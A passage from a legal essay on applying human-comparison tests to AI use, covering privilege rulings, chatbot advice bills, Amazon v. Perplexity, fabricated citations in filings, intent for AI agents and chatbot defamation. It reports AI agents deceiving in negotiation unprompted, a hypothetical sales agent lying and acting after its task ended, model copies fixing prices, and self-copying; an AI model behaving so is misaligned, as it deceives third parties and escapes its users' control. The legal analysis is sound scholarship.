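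O'Keefe prefers the Actual Approach in some cases but acknowledges that the Fictive Approach has advantages. It requires no new legal category, and it probably matches what people mean when they say a chatbot committed copyright infringement. Lawyers already reason in a similar way about the King of England. Even if nobody can prosecute him, they can call one of his acts unlawful by asking what would follow if he had no immunity.

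The Fictive Approach compares an AI with a human, as Abbott's AI legal neutrality does. An objection to the Fictive Approach may therefore not apply to the equal-treatment principle, which compares two people.

O'Keefe's strongest objection to the Fictive Approach is that AI agents may do things no human could, such as copying themselves and delegating work to the copies, predicting almost perfectly what those copies are thinking, erasing their own memories, or talking to hundreds of people at once. A jury would have to decide whether such an act would have been illegal if a human had done it.

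Some items on this list have fairly good human counterparts. A call centre talks to hundreds of people at once, and someone who shreds a diary destroys a record much as an agent does when it erases its memory. It is harder to find a counterpart for copies of a model predicting each other. Suppose two rival petrol stations each let a copy of the same model set their prices. The copies never exchange a message, but each can predict how the other will reason, and prices rise together. Antitrust law generally looks for an agreement between rivals, and asking whether two humans who could read each other's minds would have made one does not help.

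The owners of the petrol stations are easier to judge, because they are people. A court can ask whether they agreed to fix prices, with or without software. Even if it finds that they didn't, so that drivers overpay and nobody is liable, the comparison still works. Likewise, the tenant's chatbot may have been trained on more housing law than any human has read, but she is still filing one answer in one case. O'Keefe's objection is therefore a strong one to judging an autonomous agent by human standards, but a weak one when a person is using AI for help.

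O'Keefe also points out that the Fictive Approach cannot handle laws that apply only to AI agents. Suppose a statute prohibited agents from copying themselves onto computers their owners do not control. No human can break that law, so under the Fictive Approach no agent can either. This objection is decisive where the law addresses the agent, but it does not affect laws like California's SB 53, which place duties on companies, because a company can break such a law.

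Laws that apply only to AI cause a different problem for the equal-treatment principle. The no-added-burden rule can reject a compulsory label on AI cartoons because people also draw cartoons by hand. But nobody can copy themselves onto a computer without AI, so there is no equivalent act to compare, and the rule neither permits nor rejects the statute on self-copying. A legislator who accepts equal treatment everywhere else could vote for that statute without being inconsistent.

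O'Keefe also argues that courts may need new doctrines for AI, for instance about mental states or about when several copies of a model count as one actor. The Fictive Approach discourages courts from developing them, because its purpose is to avoid reasoning about AI systems in their own right. O'Keefe concedes that courts may be able to overcome this tension. It hardly arises for the tenant, since a court can ask what she knew without asking what the chatbot knew.

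For people who use agents, the most important objection concerns employer liability. Some scholars would treat the user or company behind an agent as its employer. But an employer is liable for an employee's act only if the employee committed a tort, and an agent with no duties cannot commit one. O'Keefe acknowledges that courts could still apply the rule by asking whether a human employee would have committed a tort by doing the same thing. That seems workable for most errands, so the objection is more a point about legal tidiness than a reason to give agents duties.

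The Actual Approach would add most where it is hard to hold the humans involved legally accountable. O'Keefe and colleagues give government as an example, because immunity rules often protect officials and the state from lawsuits. An official with little to fear from a court might order an agent to do something illegal, and an agent designed to obey the law would refuse. A legal duty on the agent would give developers a standard to build to, though it would not compensate victims.

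### Professional advice

The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a bill known as S7263, uses a human comparator to limit what chatbots can tell people. A chatbot's "proprietor" could not let it give any substantive response, information or advice which, "if taken by a natural person", would amount to practising law without admission or would be a crime under the licensing rules for many other professions. The proprietor is whoever owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not a developer that only licenses the technology to somebody else. Users could sue for actual damages, and also recover their legal costs if the violation was wilful. Proprietors could not escape liability merely by telling users that the chatbot is not human.

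The "natural person" in the bill must be someone without a licence, because a licensed lawyer who gave the tenant the same advice would commit no offence. Yolin (2026) interprets the term the same way in *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*. The bill therefore compares the chatbot to the stranger outside the courthouse. It uses the reasoning of the Fictive Approach but places the duty on a company rather than on the chatbot.

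Michael Kratsios, a White House adviser on science and technology, objected to the bill. Kraus (2026), in *White House AI Framework Proposes Industry-Friendly Legislation*, reports that he suggested federal law should also displace state laws "banning particular verticals", meaning whole fields of use. His suggestion extends the White House's recommendation that states should not unduly burden the use of AI for activity that would be "lawful if performed without AI". This position makes sense if we compare using a chatbot to the tenant's research in the library, which is plainly lawful. The bill and the White House's position both rest on comparing the use of a chatbot to a human act, but they lead to opposite results because the comparisons involve different people.

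The bill has the better comparison for the company, since the company is giving advice to somebody else. But if the tenant can't afford a lawyer, she may have no advice at all without the chatbot. The ban on advice from unlicensed humans already has this effect, and a defender of equal treatment who finds it too harmful should want to relax the rule for the stranger as well.

Bloomberg Government's *New York's Bid to Ban AI Chatbot Legal Advice Has Serious Flaws* (2026) argues that the bill goes far beyond impersonation and leaves courts to guess where information ends and professional practice begins. It is right about impersonation. The bill's title refers to chatbots "impersonating" professionals, but a proprietor could still be in breach even if its chatbot repeatedly said it was not a lawyer. The complaint about vagueness applies just as much to the law for humans, because the bill takes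 its line between information and practice from that law. A chatbot may therefore tell the tenant anything a neighbour may lawfully tell her. Still, a company that answers a million tenants will face unclear cases far more often than a neighbour who answers one.

One clause would treat AI differently from people, whichever human act is used as the comparison. It would require proprietors to notify users that they are dealing with a chatbot, in type no smaller than the largest text elsewhere on the website. People who give advice have no duty to announce that they are human.

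New York has not enacted the bill. The amended version, the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill S7263A* (2025), added a definition of "covered profession". LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) dates the amendment to May 26, 2026, and the Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on June 5 without passing it. Lawmakers adjourned that week after approving other AI measures, including one on companion chatbots, according to MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026).

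Illinois and Nevada have gone further with therapy. Kraus explains that laws in both states extend the ban on unlicensed therapy to AI chatbots but give chatbots no way to obtain a licence. An unlicensed human, by contrast, can train, pass the examinations and start to practise.

This also treats companies unequally. A clinic can offer therapy by hiring licensed therapists, but one that wants to offer it through a chatbot cannot qualify, however well the chatbot performs. A supporter of the laws could reply that a licence certifies more than skill. Therapists owe duties to their patients and can lose their livelihood if they break them, a penalty that cannot apply to a chatbot.

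I find that a good reason not to license the chatbot itself, but not a reason to refuse a licence to the company that runs it. A state could test the system, require the company to carry insurance, and withdraw the licence if patients were harmed. Whether such a licence would break the no-added-burden rule again depends on what the chatbot is compared with. The licence is a new burden if the comparison is with a self-help book, which needs no licence, but a relief if it is with an unlicensed therapist, because it allows something that would otherwise be illegal.

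### A shopping agent on Amazon

*Amazon v. Perplexity* is about whether a customer's AI agent may go where the customer may. The AI company Perplexity makes a web browser called Comet, with an optional agent that the court called the Assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) describes how the Assistant works. When a user asks it to find a product on Amazon, it takes screenshots of the user's browser and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions for navigating the site. Only the user's browser communicates with Amazon's servers.

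Amazon had told Perplexity before the launch that Perplexity's AI products were not authorised to interact with the store. Perplexity declined to make the Assistant identify itself in a way that would have let Amazon block it. In November 2025 Amazon sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the anti-hacking statute that the Supreme Court narrowed in *Van Buren*, and under a similar California law.

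Using AI to shop online could be compared to walking into a shop with a very good shopping guide, or to staying at home and sending a personal shopper whom the owner has banned. The owner can turn the personal shopper away even if the customer supplied the list and the money. In March 2026 a district judge took a view close to this and granted Amazon an injunction. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that her ruling extended the principle in *Facebook v. Power Ventures* that a platform can revoke a third party's access even if the user consents.

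The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, vacated the injunction on August 4, 2026. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports the court's view that "access" means "entering a computer system itself". The statute punishes "whoever" does this without authorisation, and the court read "whoever" as a person. It called the Assistant "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). Since Perplexity's servers had never contacted Amazon's, it was the user who had entered Amazon's system, not Perplexity. In effect, the court compared the user to a customer with a shopping guide. It also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

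That choice depended on how Perplexity had arranged its computers. If it had run the browser on its own machines, the customer could have typed the same request and bought the same kettle, but Perplexity's computers would have contacted Amazon's. Ropes & Gray think the result might then be different. A law against breaking into computers can reasonably depend on whose computer gained access. But that is a much poorer way to decide in general whether to treat an agent's act as its user's, and the court did not propose it for that purpose, writing, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

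Eric Goldman, whose blog published McCarthy's article, adds two older cases. In *Cablevision*, a court held that customers using a company's hosted video recorders made the copies themselves because they pressed the button. But in *Ticketmaster v. RMG*, Ticketmaster won against a company that, on Goldman's reading, supplied ticket-buying software to brokers and helped them run it. Goldman expects courts to examine how much help a provider gives, and to treat the provider as the actor once it crosses "some undefined and currently invisible line".

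The ruling may have moved the risk from Perplexity to its users. If the user is the one who enters Amazon's website, the user may also be the one who breaks Amazon's terms of service, and the court noted that Amazon can still regulate access through those terms. The equal-treatment principle probably allows this, because a court that enforces a shop's ban on AI agents as it would a ban on personal shoppers treats the two alike. But if most websites adopted such bans, people could seldom use their legal freedom to shop with AI.

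On August 18, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on September 10. In the appeal, the court decided only that Amazon was unlikely to win on its anti-hacking claims, which continue in the district court, according to HaystackID.

### Conversations about a lawsuit

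The tenant might also worry that her landlord's lawyer will demand to see her chats. US law offers two main protections. Attorney-client privilege covers confidential communications between a client and a lawyer made to get or give legal advice. The work-product doctrine covers material prepared for litigation, but a party can lose this protection by disclosing the material in certain ways.

In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) refused both protections to Bradley Heppner, an executive charged with defrauding investors of more than $150 million. After learning he was a target of the investigation, Heppner had used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to write reports about his possible defence, which his lawyers had not asked him to do. The FBI seized about thirty-one of these documents when it searched his home. Heppner argued that they were privileged because he had written them to talk to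 his lawyers and had later shared them with those lawyers.

Rakoff, a federal judge in New York, compared Heppner's use of Claude with several human acts. Claude was not an attorney, and a conversation about law between two people who are not attorneys is not privileged. The documents also differed from private notes that a client means to show a lawyer, because Heppner had first shared them with a third party. But if his lawyers had told him to use Claude, it might arguably have resembled a highly trained professional working as the lawyer's agent. Privilege can cover communications with such an agent, so the same chats might have been protected.

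A week earlier, in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan had protected the AI materials of a woman representing herself in a civil suit. The defendants argued that she had given up work-product protection by using ChatGPT. According to NDNY-FCBA, a bar association, the judge replied that she would lose it only by disclosing the materials to an adversary, or in a way likely to reach one. He wrote that AI programs are "tools, not persons", even if they have "administrators somewhere in the background". Paul, Weiss' *Federal Courts Reach Different Outcomes* quotes his warning that the defendants' argument "would nullify work-product protection in nearly every modern drafting environment".

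The two rulings conflict less than they seem to, and a judge could consistently accept both results. McGuireWoods' *Courts Begin to Address AI's Evidentiary Issues* (2026) points out that *Warner* did not decide anything about attorney-client privilege. That privilege requires communication with a lawyer, so the fact that a chatbot is not a person weakens the user's claim to it. Losing work-product protection requires disclosure to somebody, so the same fact helps the user there.

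They disagree about work product, but not mainly about AI. Rakoff held that the doctrine protects lawyers' thinking, and that Heppner had acted on his own. Right or wrong, that reasoning applies equally to work done without AI, so Heppner would also have lost if he had written the reports by hand in a notebook. Rakoff also rejected an earlier New York decision that didn't involve chatbots at all, but a litigant's communications with her future husband.

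His finding on confidentiality is more open to attack, because it seems odd to treat Claude as too little like a person to be a lawyer but enough like one to be a third party. The better explanation is that the third party was Anthropic, whose privacy policy let it keep users' conversations, train models on them and disclose them to others, including government authorities. On this view, confidentiality depends on who can read the conversation. A model that ran entirely on Heppner's own laptop would have disclosed nothing to anyone. An online word processor with the same privacy policy as Claude would also have raised the problem.

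Commentators have proposed other comparisons. Langan, Herrera and Nugent (2026), in *Gen-AI Functions as an Interlocutor*, defend *Heppner* by treating generative AI as a partner in conversation. Bloomberg Law's *Groundbreaking AI Privilege Opinion Offers Roadmap for Counsel* considers the chats no more privileged than a Google search. But whether software answers back has little bearing on who can read what the user typed. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, criticise the ruling and argue that under it a defendant who used an AI translator to talk to his lawyer would lose privilege. Their example is a serious problem for the finding on confidentiality, since a client who needs a translator cannot talk to a lawyer without one. It does not weaken the finding that Claude was not an attorney, because the defendant in the example is talking to a real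 lawyer.

Courts are still divided. Baker Donelson's *Are Your AI Chats Discoverable* counts at least eight opinions in roughly four months, and they do not all agree. A federal court in Colorado followed *Warner* in March 2026, and Jones Walker reports two more decisions in users' favor in June. A Texas judge protected a non-lawyer's chats as work product, and a New York state judge blocked a subpoena for a litigant's entire ChatGPT account, holding that using an AI tool does not give up confidentiality. These are all trial-court rulings, so whether the tenant's chats are protected may depend on the judge.

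## Intent, knowledge and care when AI does part of the act

After a court has found the right human act for comparison, it often still has to decide what the defendant intended, knew or should have known. Someone who acts without AI both wants the result and picks the means, but someone who uses AI may want only the result while software picks the means. Software has no intentions or knowledge of the kind legislators had in mind.

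Suppose someone uses an AI agent to sell a van that has been in a serious crash, and the buyer gets a message saying the van has never had an accident. Fraud ordinarily requires a false statement by someone who knows it is false or doesn't care whether it is true. The seller's fault therefore depends on how that message came about. The seller may have told the agent to hide the crash, or may have sent the message without reading it after the model made up the claim. Or the seller may have asked only for the best price, and the agent denied the crash even though it had the repair bill.

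### A user who intends the wrong

A seller who tells the agent to hide the crash commits fraud, just as if the seller had typed the message. Criminal law covered such cases long before AI, under the doctrine of innocent agency. Someone who sends poison by an unsuspecting courier is guilty of the poisoning, and the courier is not. The AI agent's lack of a guilty mind makes no difference, because the seller has one. The seller's instructions may also make the case easier to prove, since they record in writing what the seller wanted.

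Utah has put this rule into its criminal code. Under Utah Code's *Culpability Generally*, a person may be guilty of an offence if they commit it with the aid of generative AI or intentionally prompt generative AI to commit it. The legislature added this section in 2024, next to a similar one about drones. The section probably changes little. Its definition of generative AI comes from the state's consumer law and covers only systems designed to simulate conversation with a consumer. A program that breaks into computers without simulating conversation might therefore fall outside the definition, but a prosecutor could still charge its user under ordinary hacking law.

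Liability here falls on the user. In the UK taskforce's view, the developer is unlikely to share it under English law. The White House has proposed stopping US states from penalising developers for what third parties do with their models.

### A careless user

The seller who sent the message unread did not know it was false, so fraud would be hard to prove. The buyer might still have a claim for negligent misrepresentation, a tort that compensates people who rely on a careless false statement by someone who owed them a duty of care.

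*Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the case about the bereavement fare, was decided on this tort. According to the law firm Lerners, the tribunal found that Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care, that its chatbot's statement was untrue or misleading, that the airline was negligent in making it, and that Moffatt relied on it and lost money. *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man* (Thompson, 2024) reports that the airline "did not take reasonable care to ensure its chatbot was accurate" and that the award included $650.88 in damages. The airline had argued that Moffatt should have followed the chatbot's link to the correct policy.

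The tribunal did not have to attribute knowledge to Air Canada's chatbot, because the airline was at fault and had itself put the chatbot on its website. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental development of older law about pre-programmed tools.

This reasoning has a weakness, though Air Canada did not benefit from it. An airline generally has to pay when a human clerk carelessly gives a wrong answer, even if it chose and trained the clerk well. If only the airline's own care counts, an airline that had tested its chatbot thoroughly might owe nothing for the same answer. It would then have escaped liability by replacing the clerk with software, which the no-exemption rule forbids.

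Courts have dealt much more often with lawyers who file invented citations. A lawyer signs the brief and must check it, so there is rarely any doubt about who is responsible. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers relied on ChatGPT for research and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. According to Charlotin's database of such rulings, *AI Hallucination Cases*, they stood by the decisions when challenged and filed what they said were copies, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge Castel fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000 and made them write to every judge whose name appeared on an invented opinion. He found bad faith, mainly because of how they behaved after the court started asking questions.

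Later courts have not always required bad faith for sanctions. A lawyer named Amarsingh told the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, that she had not meant to mislead it with seven fabricated citations from ChatGPT. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* reports that the court sanctioned her anyway. The court applied an objective test, under which failing to confirm that the cases existed was reckless regardless of her intent.

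In *United States v. Farris*, the Sixth Circuit removed a defendant's appointed lawyer from the appeal in April 2026 and refused to pay him. According to the State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2026), one issue was whether he had met his obligations under Rule 5.3, which governs how lawyers supervise nonlawyer assistants. That rule suggests a good comparison with a lawyer who signs a paralegal's draft without checking it. AEI's *A Ceaseless Struggle* quotes the court as writing that a lawyer's duties of competence and candour "apply no matter the tools attorneys use".

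The Fifth Circuit considered but decided against a rule requiring lawyers, and litigants without lawyers, to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that a human had checked its output. Many of the thirteen comments on the proposal objected that existing rules already required accuracy, and the court agreed. Elrod (2026) recounts this history in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, while fining a lawyer, Heather Hersh, $2,500. Hersh's reply brief contained sixteen fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements, and she had given the court evasive answers about them. The Fifth Circuit thus followed the equal-treatment principle both in punishing the false brief under its ordinary powers and in imposing no extra paperwork on lawyers who use AI properly.

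Penalties vary widely. Two lawyers in another Sixth Circuit case had to pay more than $100,000, according to Dinsmore's *6th Circuit Court of Appeals Issues Six-Figure Sanctions for Three AI-Hallucinated Appeals*. In Delaware, a magistrate judge found that three lawyers had broken conduct rules but sanctioned only two. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* explains that the third had received the filing at the last minute and took responsibility for its errors anyway. The law firm Kegler Brown concludes that courts agree on the duty to verify but differ on how harshly to punish a breach. Judges also differ over penalties for mistakes lawyers make without AI, so this variation does not count against the no-exemption rule.

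*Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026) reports that Charlotin had identified 2,334 cases worldwide by late November 2026. The quarterly number fell during the year from 462 to 435 and then 376, with 117 so far in the last quarter. The decline is weak evidence that sanctions deter lawyers, because Charlotin attributes it largely to better AI models. Some errors may also have become harder to catch. Elrod observed in February that the errors were now often false quotations from real cases, which are harder to recognise than cases that don't exist.

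### Statutes against blaming the AI

In its analysis of AB 316, the California Senate Judiciary Committee described only one attempt at a defence of this kind, Air Canada's claim that its chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The committee knew of no defendant who had succeeded with such a defence, so the statute barred it before courts had accepted it.

Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, feared that the bill would also keep out legitimate evidence, such as evidence about whether anyone could have foreseen the harm. Senators responded with an amendment on September 2, 2025, according to the Senate floor analysis. The enacted text, in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, expressly allows such evidence.

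The amendment requires judges to make a fine distinction, because evidence that an agent acted on its own will often also be evidence that nobody could have expected what it did. AB 316 also does not lighten the plaintiff's burden of proof, as one of its supporters, the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, acknowledged. The buyer still has to prove that the seller was dishonest or careless.

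Utah acted earlier, with a provision in the Utah Code (2024) that the legislature has since moved to another chapter. The current text, in Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), makes it no defence that generative AI "made the violative statement", "undertook the violative act" or helped further the violation. The provision is narrower than AB 316 because it covers only the statutes that the state's Division of Consumer Protection enforces. The same chapter requires a business to disclose that a customer is talking to AI if the customer clearly asks. Utah has therefore adopted the no-exemption rule for consumer law but not the no-added-burden rule.

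### A lawful request and an unlawful means

Neither statute helps the buyer much if the seller asked only for the best price and the agent denied the crash despite having the repair bill in its files. The seller didn't know about the message and so committed no fraud. If the agent had a good record, the seller may not have been careless either.

A human broker who told the same lie would be liable, and the seller probably would be too, because the law generally holds people liable for misrepresentations their agents make within their authority. With an AI agent, there is no broker to sue and nobody whose knowledge the law can attribute to the seller. Under contract law, a buyer can often cancel a sale over an important false statement, even an innocent one, but getting the price back won't compensate the buyer for injuries caused by the hidden damage.

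In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay tested how AI agents bargain when left to choose their own tactics. In 100 simulated negotiations over a software licence, one agent had instructions to keep the cost down and the other to maximise revenue. The agents invented budget limits and cost constraints, though nobody had told them to bluff. The experiment shows that an agent with a lawful goal can adopt deceptive means its user never mentioned. It does not show that AI agents commit fraud, because people often bluff about their budgets, usually lawfully.

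*Operational Agency*, by Anirban Mukherjee and Hannah Chang, describes a hypothetical user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system sends out other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user can argue that the request was too general to count as an act of copying or as knowledge of it, and that nobody could have supervised the agents. The developer can argue that the system has many lawful uses. On this analysis, the copyright owner may have nobody to hold liable.

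Legal scholars have proposed several ways to fill the gap. In *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, Ayres and Balkin (2024) propose that courts mostly stop looking for a state of mind. The law would presume that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. Where a rule requires purpose, knowledge or recklessness from a human, the people who design, maintain and use the program would have to act reasonably instead. In the van example, a court would ask whether the developer took reasonable steps to stop its sales agent from making false statements, and whether it was reasonable for the seller to give the agent wide discretion. The buyer could win without proving that anyone knew of the lie, but would lose if the developer and the seller had both been careful.

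Ayres and Balkin say that nobody should owe less care because they used an AI agent where they could have used a person. That is the no-exemption rule, but their proposal goes further. Under it, a seller who uses AI could face a fraud claim for carelessness, whereas a seller who writes the message personally commits fraud only by knowing that it is false or not caring whether it is true. They argue that the law requires proof of a guilty mind to protect human liberty and to avoid deterring innocent conduct, and that AI has no liberty to protect. But the defendants are people, and a strict enough standard could deter them from using AI for innocent purposes. Their argument is stronger against a company that sells a million copies of a sales agent than against someone selling a van.

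Gervais and Nay keep the concept of intent but detach it from minds. They point out that courts already do this in contract law, where a person who signs an agreement as a private joke can still be bound by it, and in criminal law, where corporations can be guilty of crimes that require intent. They would have courts consider five factors before treating an AI's conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose:

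- how far the system chose its own means;
- whether it kept pursuing its goal when it met obstacles;
- whether its design encouraged people to rely on it;
- how hard its behaviour is to explain;
- how risky the setting is.

The legal consequences would then fall on the people and companies behind the system.

The van seller's agent chose the lie on its own, and the buyer had reason to rely on what it said, so a court in a civil suit could treat the false statement as deliberate and attribute it to the seller. But Gervais and Nay don't say how much each factor should count, so another judge could decide the same case differently. The factor about explanation is also a strange sign of intent. If nobody can reconstruct why the agent denied the crash, that is a reason not to make the buyer prove why, but it doesn't make the denial more deliberate. Gervais and Nay would accept this, since they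 regard attribution as a practical choice about responsibility, not a discovery about the machine.

They are more cautious about crimes, and would not attribute a guilty mind to AI at all. A person could instead be guilty of recklessness for deploying a system despite knowing of a substantial and unjustifiable risk. In their other experiment, they ran fifty trials in which they asked an agent to build a web server and then sabotaged its working environment, for example by removing software it needed. The agent often changed its methods, sometimes switching programming languages, but never changed its goal. A company that has seen such results can hardly claim that it didn't expect its agents to persist, though someone who downloaded an agent last week to sell a van probably can.

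Mukherjee and Chang start from what they call functional equivalence. Where nobody can separate the human's contribution from the AI's, they think the law should treat the two as equivalent when it allocates rights and responsibilities. In the van example, the denial would count as if a person had written it. This is close to the equal-treatment principle and has the same difficulty, because the result depends on which person we imagine writing the denial. If it is the seller, the seller has lied, but if it is an independent salesperson, the seller may owe much less.

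*Operational Agency* proposes to trace responsibility more precisely by using features of the AI as evidence of human fault. The system's pursuit of goals would stand in for intent, its ability to predict outcomes for foresight, and its safety features for the standard of care. A court would then map how the developer, the deployer and the user each contributed. For the van, the missing safeguards would be the most useful evidence, because somebody decided to release a sales agent without a check on false statements. The agent's pursuit of a high price is much weaker evidence, because it shows that a person chose a lawful goal but not that anyone chose to lie.

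Holding the seller liable as an employer is for an employee would give the buyer the simplest claim, because the seller would have to pay even if blameless. Gervais and Nay suggest that an AI agent's instructions could define the scope of its job, so a broad instruction such as "get the best price" would expose the user to more liability than a narrow one.

This approach treats a seller who uses AI like one who employs a salesperson, and it closes the gap that *Moffatt* left for a careful airline. But it suits Air Canada better than the van seller. An airline chooses its chatbot, tests it and can withdraw it, much as it trains and dismisses staff, and it can spread the cost of mistakes over many passengers. A private seller with an off-the-shelf agent has little of that control. Yao's comparison with an independent contractor may be fairer in that case, and the buyer might have a better claim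 against the company that runs the agent.

A sensible approach to civil claims would make businesses that put AI agents in charge of dealing with the public liable for them as employers are for employees, and hold developers and private users to a duty of reasonable care. Criminal liability should still depend on what a person knew or intended, unless the offence requires less than that for every defendant.

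### Steps that nobody directed

Suppose the van seller told the buyer about the crash and then forgot about the agent. Months later, the agent is still running and can still unlock the van through an app. It arranges another viewing and opens the doors for a stranger, who steals the new owner's tools. The seller's request ended with the sale, so the agent is no longer doing anything the seller wants.

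The new owner could argue that the seller was careless to leave the agent running, or that the developer should have made it stop once the job was done. Either might reply that nobody could have foreseen such an odd chain of events. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, an article on personal injuries caused by AI agents, argues that developers should not escape liability merely because the exact causal path was novel, complex or obscure. But as with the Law Commission's household robot, a negligence claim still fails if the seller and the developer both took reasonable care.

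If a former employee had kept a key and opened the van for a stranger, the seller might well owe nothing, because the job was over. The former employee would be personally liable, though perhaps unable to pay. Replacing that person with software removes the one defendant whom the victim could certainly have sued. Under the test applied to the Law Commission's liability gaps, this gap breaks the no-exemption rule, because somebody would have been liable for the comparable human act.

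Strict liability for the seller would fill the gap, but it would make the seller pay where someone who had used a human helper would not. Treating users equally therefore conflicts here with protecting victims equally, as keeping the same rules conflicted with keeping the same protection in Lessig's argument about the internet. An insurance requirement could reduce the conflict by spreading the cost over all users, but a requirement that applied only to AI would break the no-added-burden rule.

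Sometimes the victim cannot find a responsible human. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the scholar Shruti Rajagopalan, who argues that making AI a legal person is neither necessary nor sufficient to solve this. The law has recognised non-human persons for two thousand years, including corporations, Hindu idols and rivers, but always through human officeholders it can find, question, prosecute and replace. Gervais and Nay note that in several US states an AI system can already operate a limited liability company without continuous human oversight. A victim could sue such a company, but that would achieve little if it had no money and nobody in charge for a court to question.

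Gervais and Nay suggest that legislatures could punish people for deploying inadequately controlled AI in risky settings, even if no harm follows. Prosecutors would have to prove only that someone knowingly took an unjustifiable risk by deploying the system, not that anyone intended what it later did. An offence that applied only to AI would break the no-added-burden rule if it remained lawful to release an equally dangerous machine without AI. A legislature could avoid this by making it an offence to leave any dangerous automatic system running without adequate control, whether or not it uses AI.

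## Defamation: false statements written by AI

Defamation is the wrong of damaging somebody's reputation with a false statement. Defamation law developed for statements whose words a person chose, but a language model can produce a damaging falsehood that no person wrote, checked or believed.

The elements of defamation differ a little from place to place. Delaware Superior Court's *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) lists five for Delaware: the statement must be defamatory, the defendant must have published it to a third party, it must refer to the plaintiff, the third party must understand its defamatory character, and the plaintiff must suffer an injury. Telling one other person counts as publishing. The opinion also sets out Tennessee law, which adds a requirement of fault. The defendant must have known that the statement was false, recklessly disregarded the truth, or been negligent in failing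 to find it out.

Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public figures in the United States have also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. They must prove this by clear and convincing evidence. If the defendant is an organisation, the plaintiff must show this state of mind in the people responsible for the publication, which is difficult when software produced the words and nobody at the organisation saw them.

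This is straightforward when a person publishes what an AI wrote. Suppose a blogger asks a chatbot for a profile of a local councillor and posts it, including an invented conviction for theft. The no-exemption rule requires the same result as if the blogger had printed a tip from an unreliable acquaintance. If the chatbot displayed a warning about possible errors, that would count against the blogger, because posting an unchecked accusation is more reckless after reading such a warning.

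Suppose the blogger posts nothing, but a hundred residents each ask the chatbot about the councillor and read about the invented conviction. If anyone is liable, it is the company behind the chatbot. A court could compare that company with an author, a newspaper that prints its reporters' work, a search engine that only points to what other people wrote, or a careless research assistant who answers questions in private. Each comparison fits some elements of defamation better than others.

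### Whether the output states a fact

In 2023 the journalist Fred Riehl asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit brought by the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group. The summary falsely stated that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of defrauding the foundation and embezzling its money. Walters was not a party to the suit, according to Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age*. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) reports that Riehl found within an hour and a half that the claim was untrue.

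Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 Judge Tracie Cason ruled for the company without a trial. She gave three independent reasons, concerning the meaning of the statement, fault and damage (Tedone, 2026, *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability*).

Under Georgia law, a statement can be defamatory only if people could reasonably understand it as "describing actual facts about the plaintiff". Cason found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have understood ChatGPT's output that way. According to her order, quoted in MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025), ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" him that it "can and does sometimes provide factually inaccurate information".

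This ruling fits the comparison with a research assistant fairly well. If a human assistant known for mistakes had told Riehl the same thing in private, with the same warnings, a court would also have considered what Riehl knew about the assistant. So the ruling need not be an exemption for AI. But it depends heavily on Riehl being a journalist who received several warnings and could check the answer. A landlord who asks a chatbot about a prospective tenant may see one line of small print and have nothing to check the answer against.

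A human author could not escape liability with a general warning. If a newspaper printed "some of our stories are false" on every page and then reported that the councillor is a thief, readers would not know from the warning which stories to doubt, and the councillor's neighbours might well believe this one. The American law professor Eugene Volokh made a similar argument in *Large Libel Models?* (2023), an early and influential analysis of AI and defamation. He pointed out that people who pass on a rumour can be liable even if they call it a rumour, and that AI companies advertise their models' abilities while warning that the models make mistakes.

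A warning about a specific answer, such as "I couldn't open the lawsuit, so this is a guess", gives the reader a reason to doubt that answer. Courts that treat AI and human speakers alike should therefore give some weight to a warning attached to the doubtful claim, and very little to a notice that appears under every answer.

A German court took a stricter view than Cason of what readers should have to check. In January 2026, somebody searched Google for Verlagshaus24, a Munich publisher's online shop, along with the German word for "scam", which Google's autocomplete had suggested. Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the ordinary results, began with "Yes" and said the publisher was known for dubious business practices. The summary had mixed up the publisher with unrelated companies. On May 28, 2026, a regional court in Munich granted most of the injunction that the publisher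 and its subsidiary had requested (LG München I, 2026).

Google argued that users could check the links beside the summary and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court answered with a rule from German press law that a newspaper is responsible for a self-contained false headline even if the article corrects it, because some people read only the front page. The court held that an AI Overview is just as self-contained. It added that the feature would be much less useful if everyone had to treat it as unreliable and check every link.

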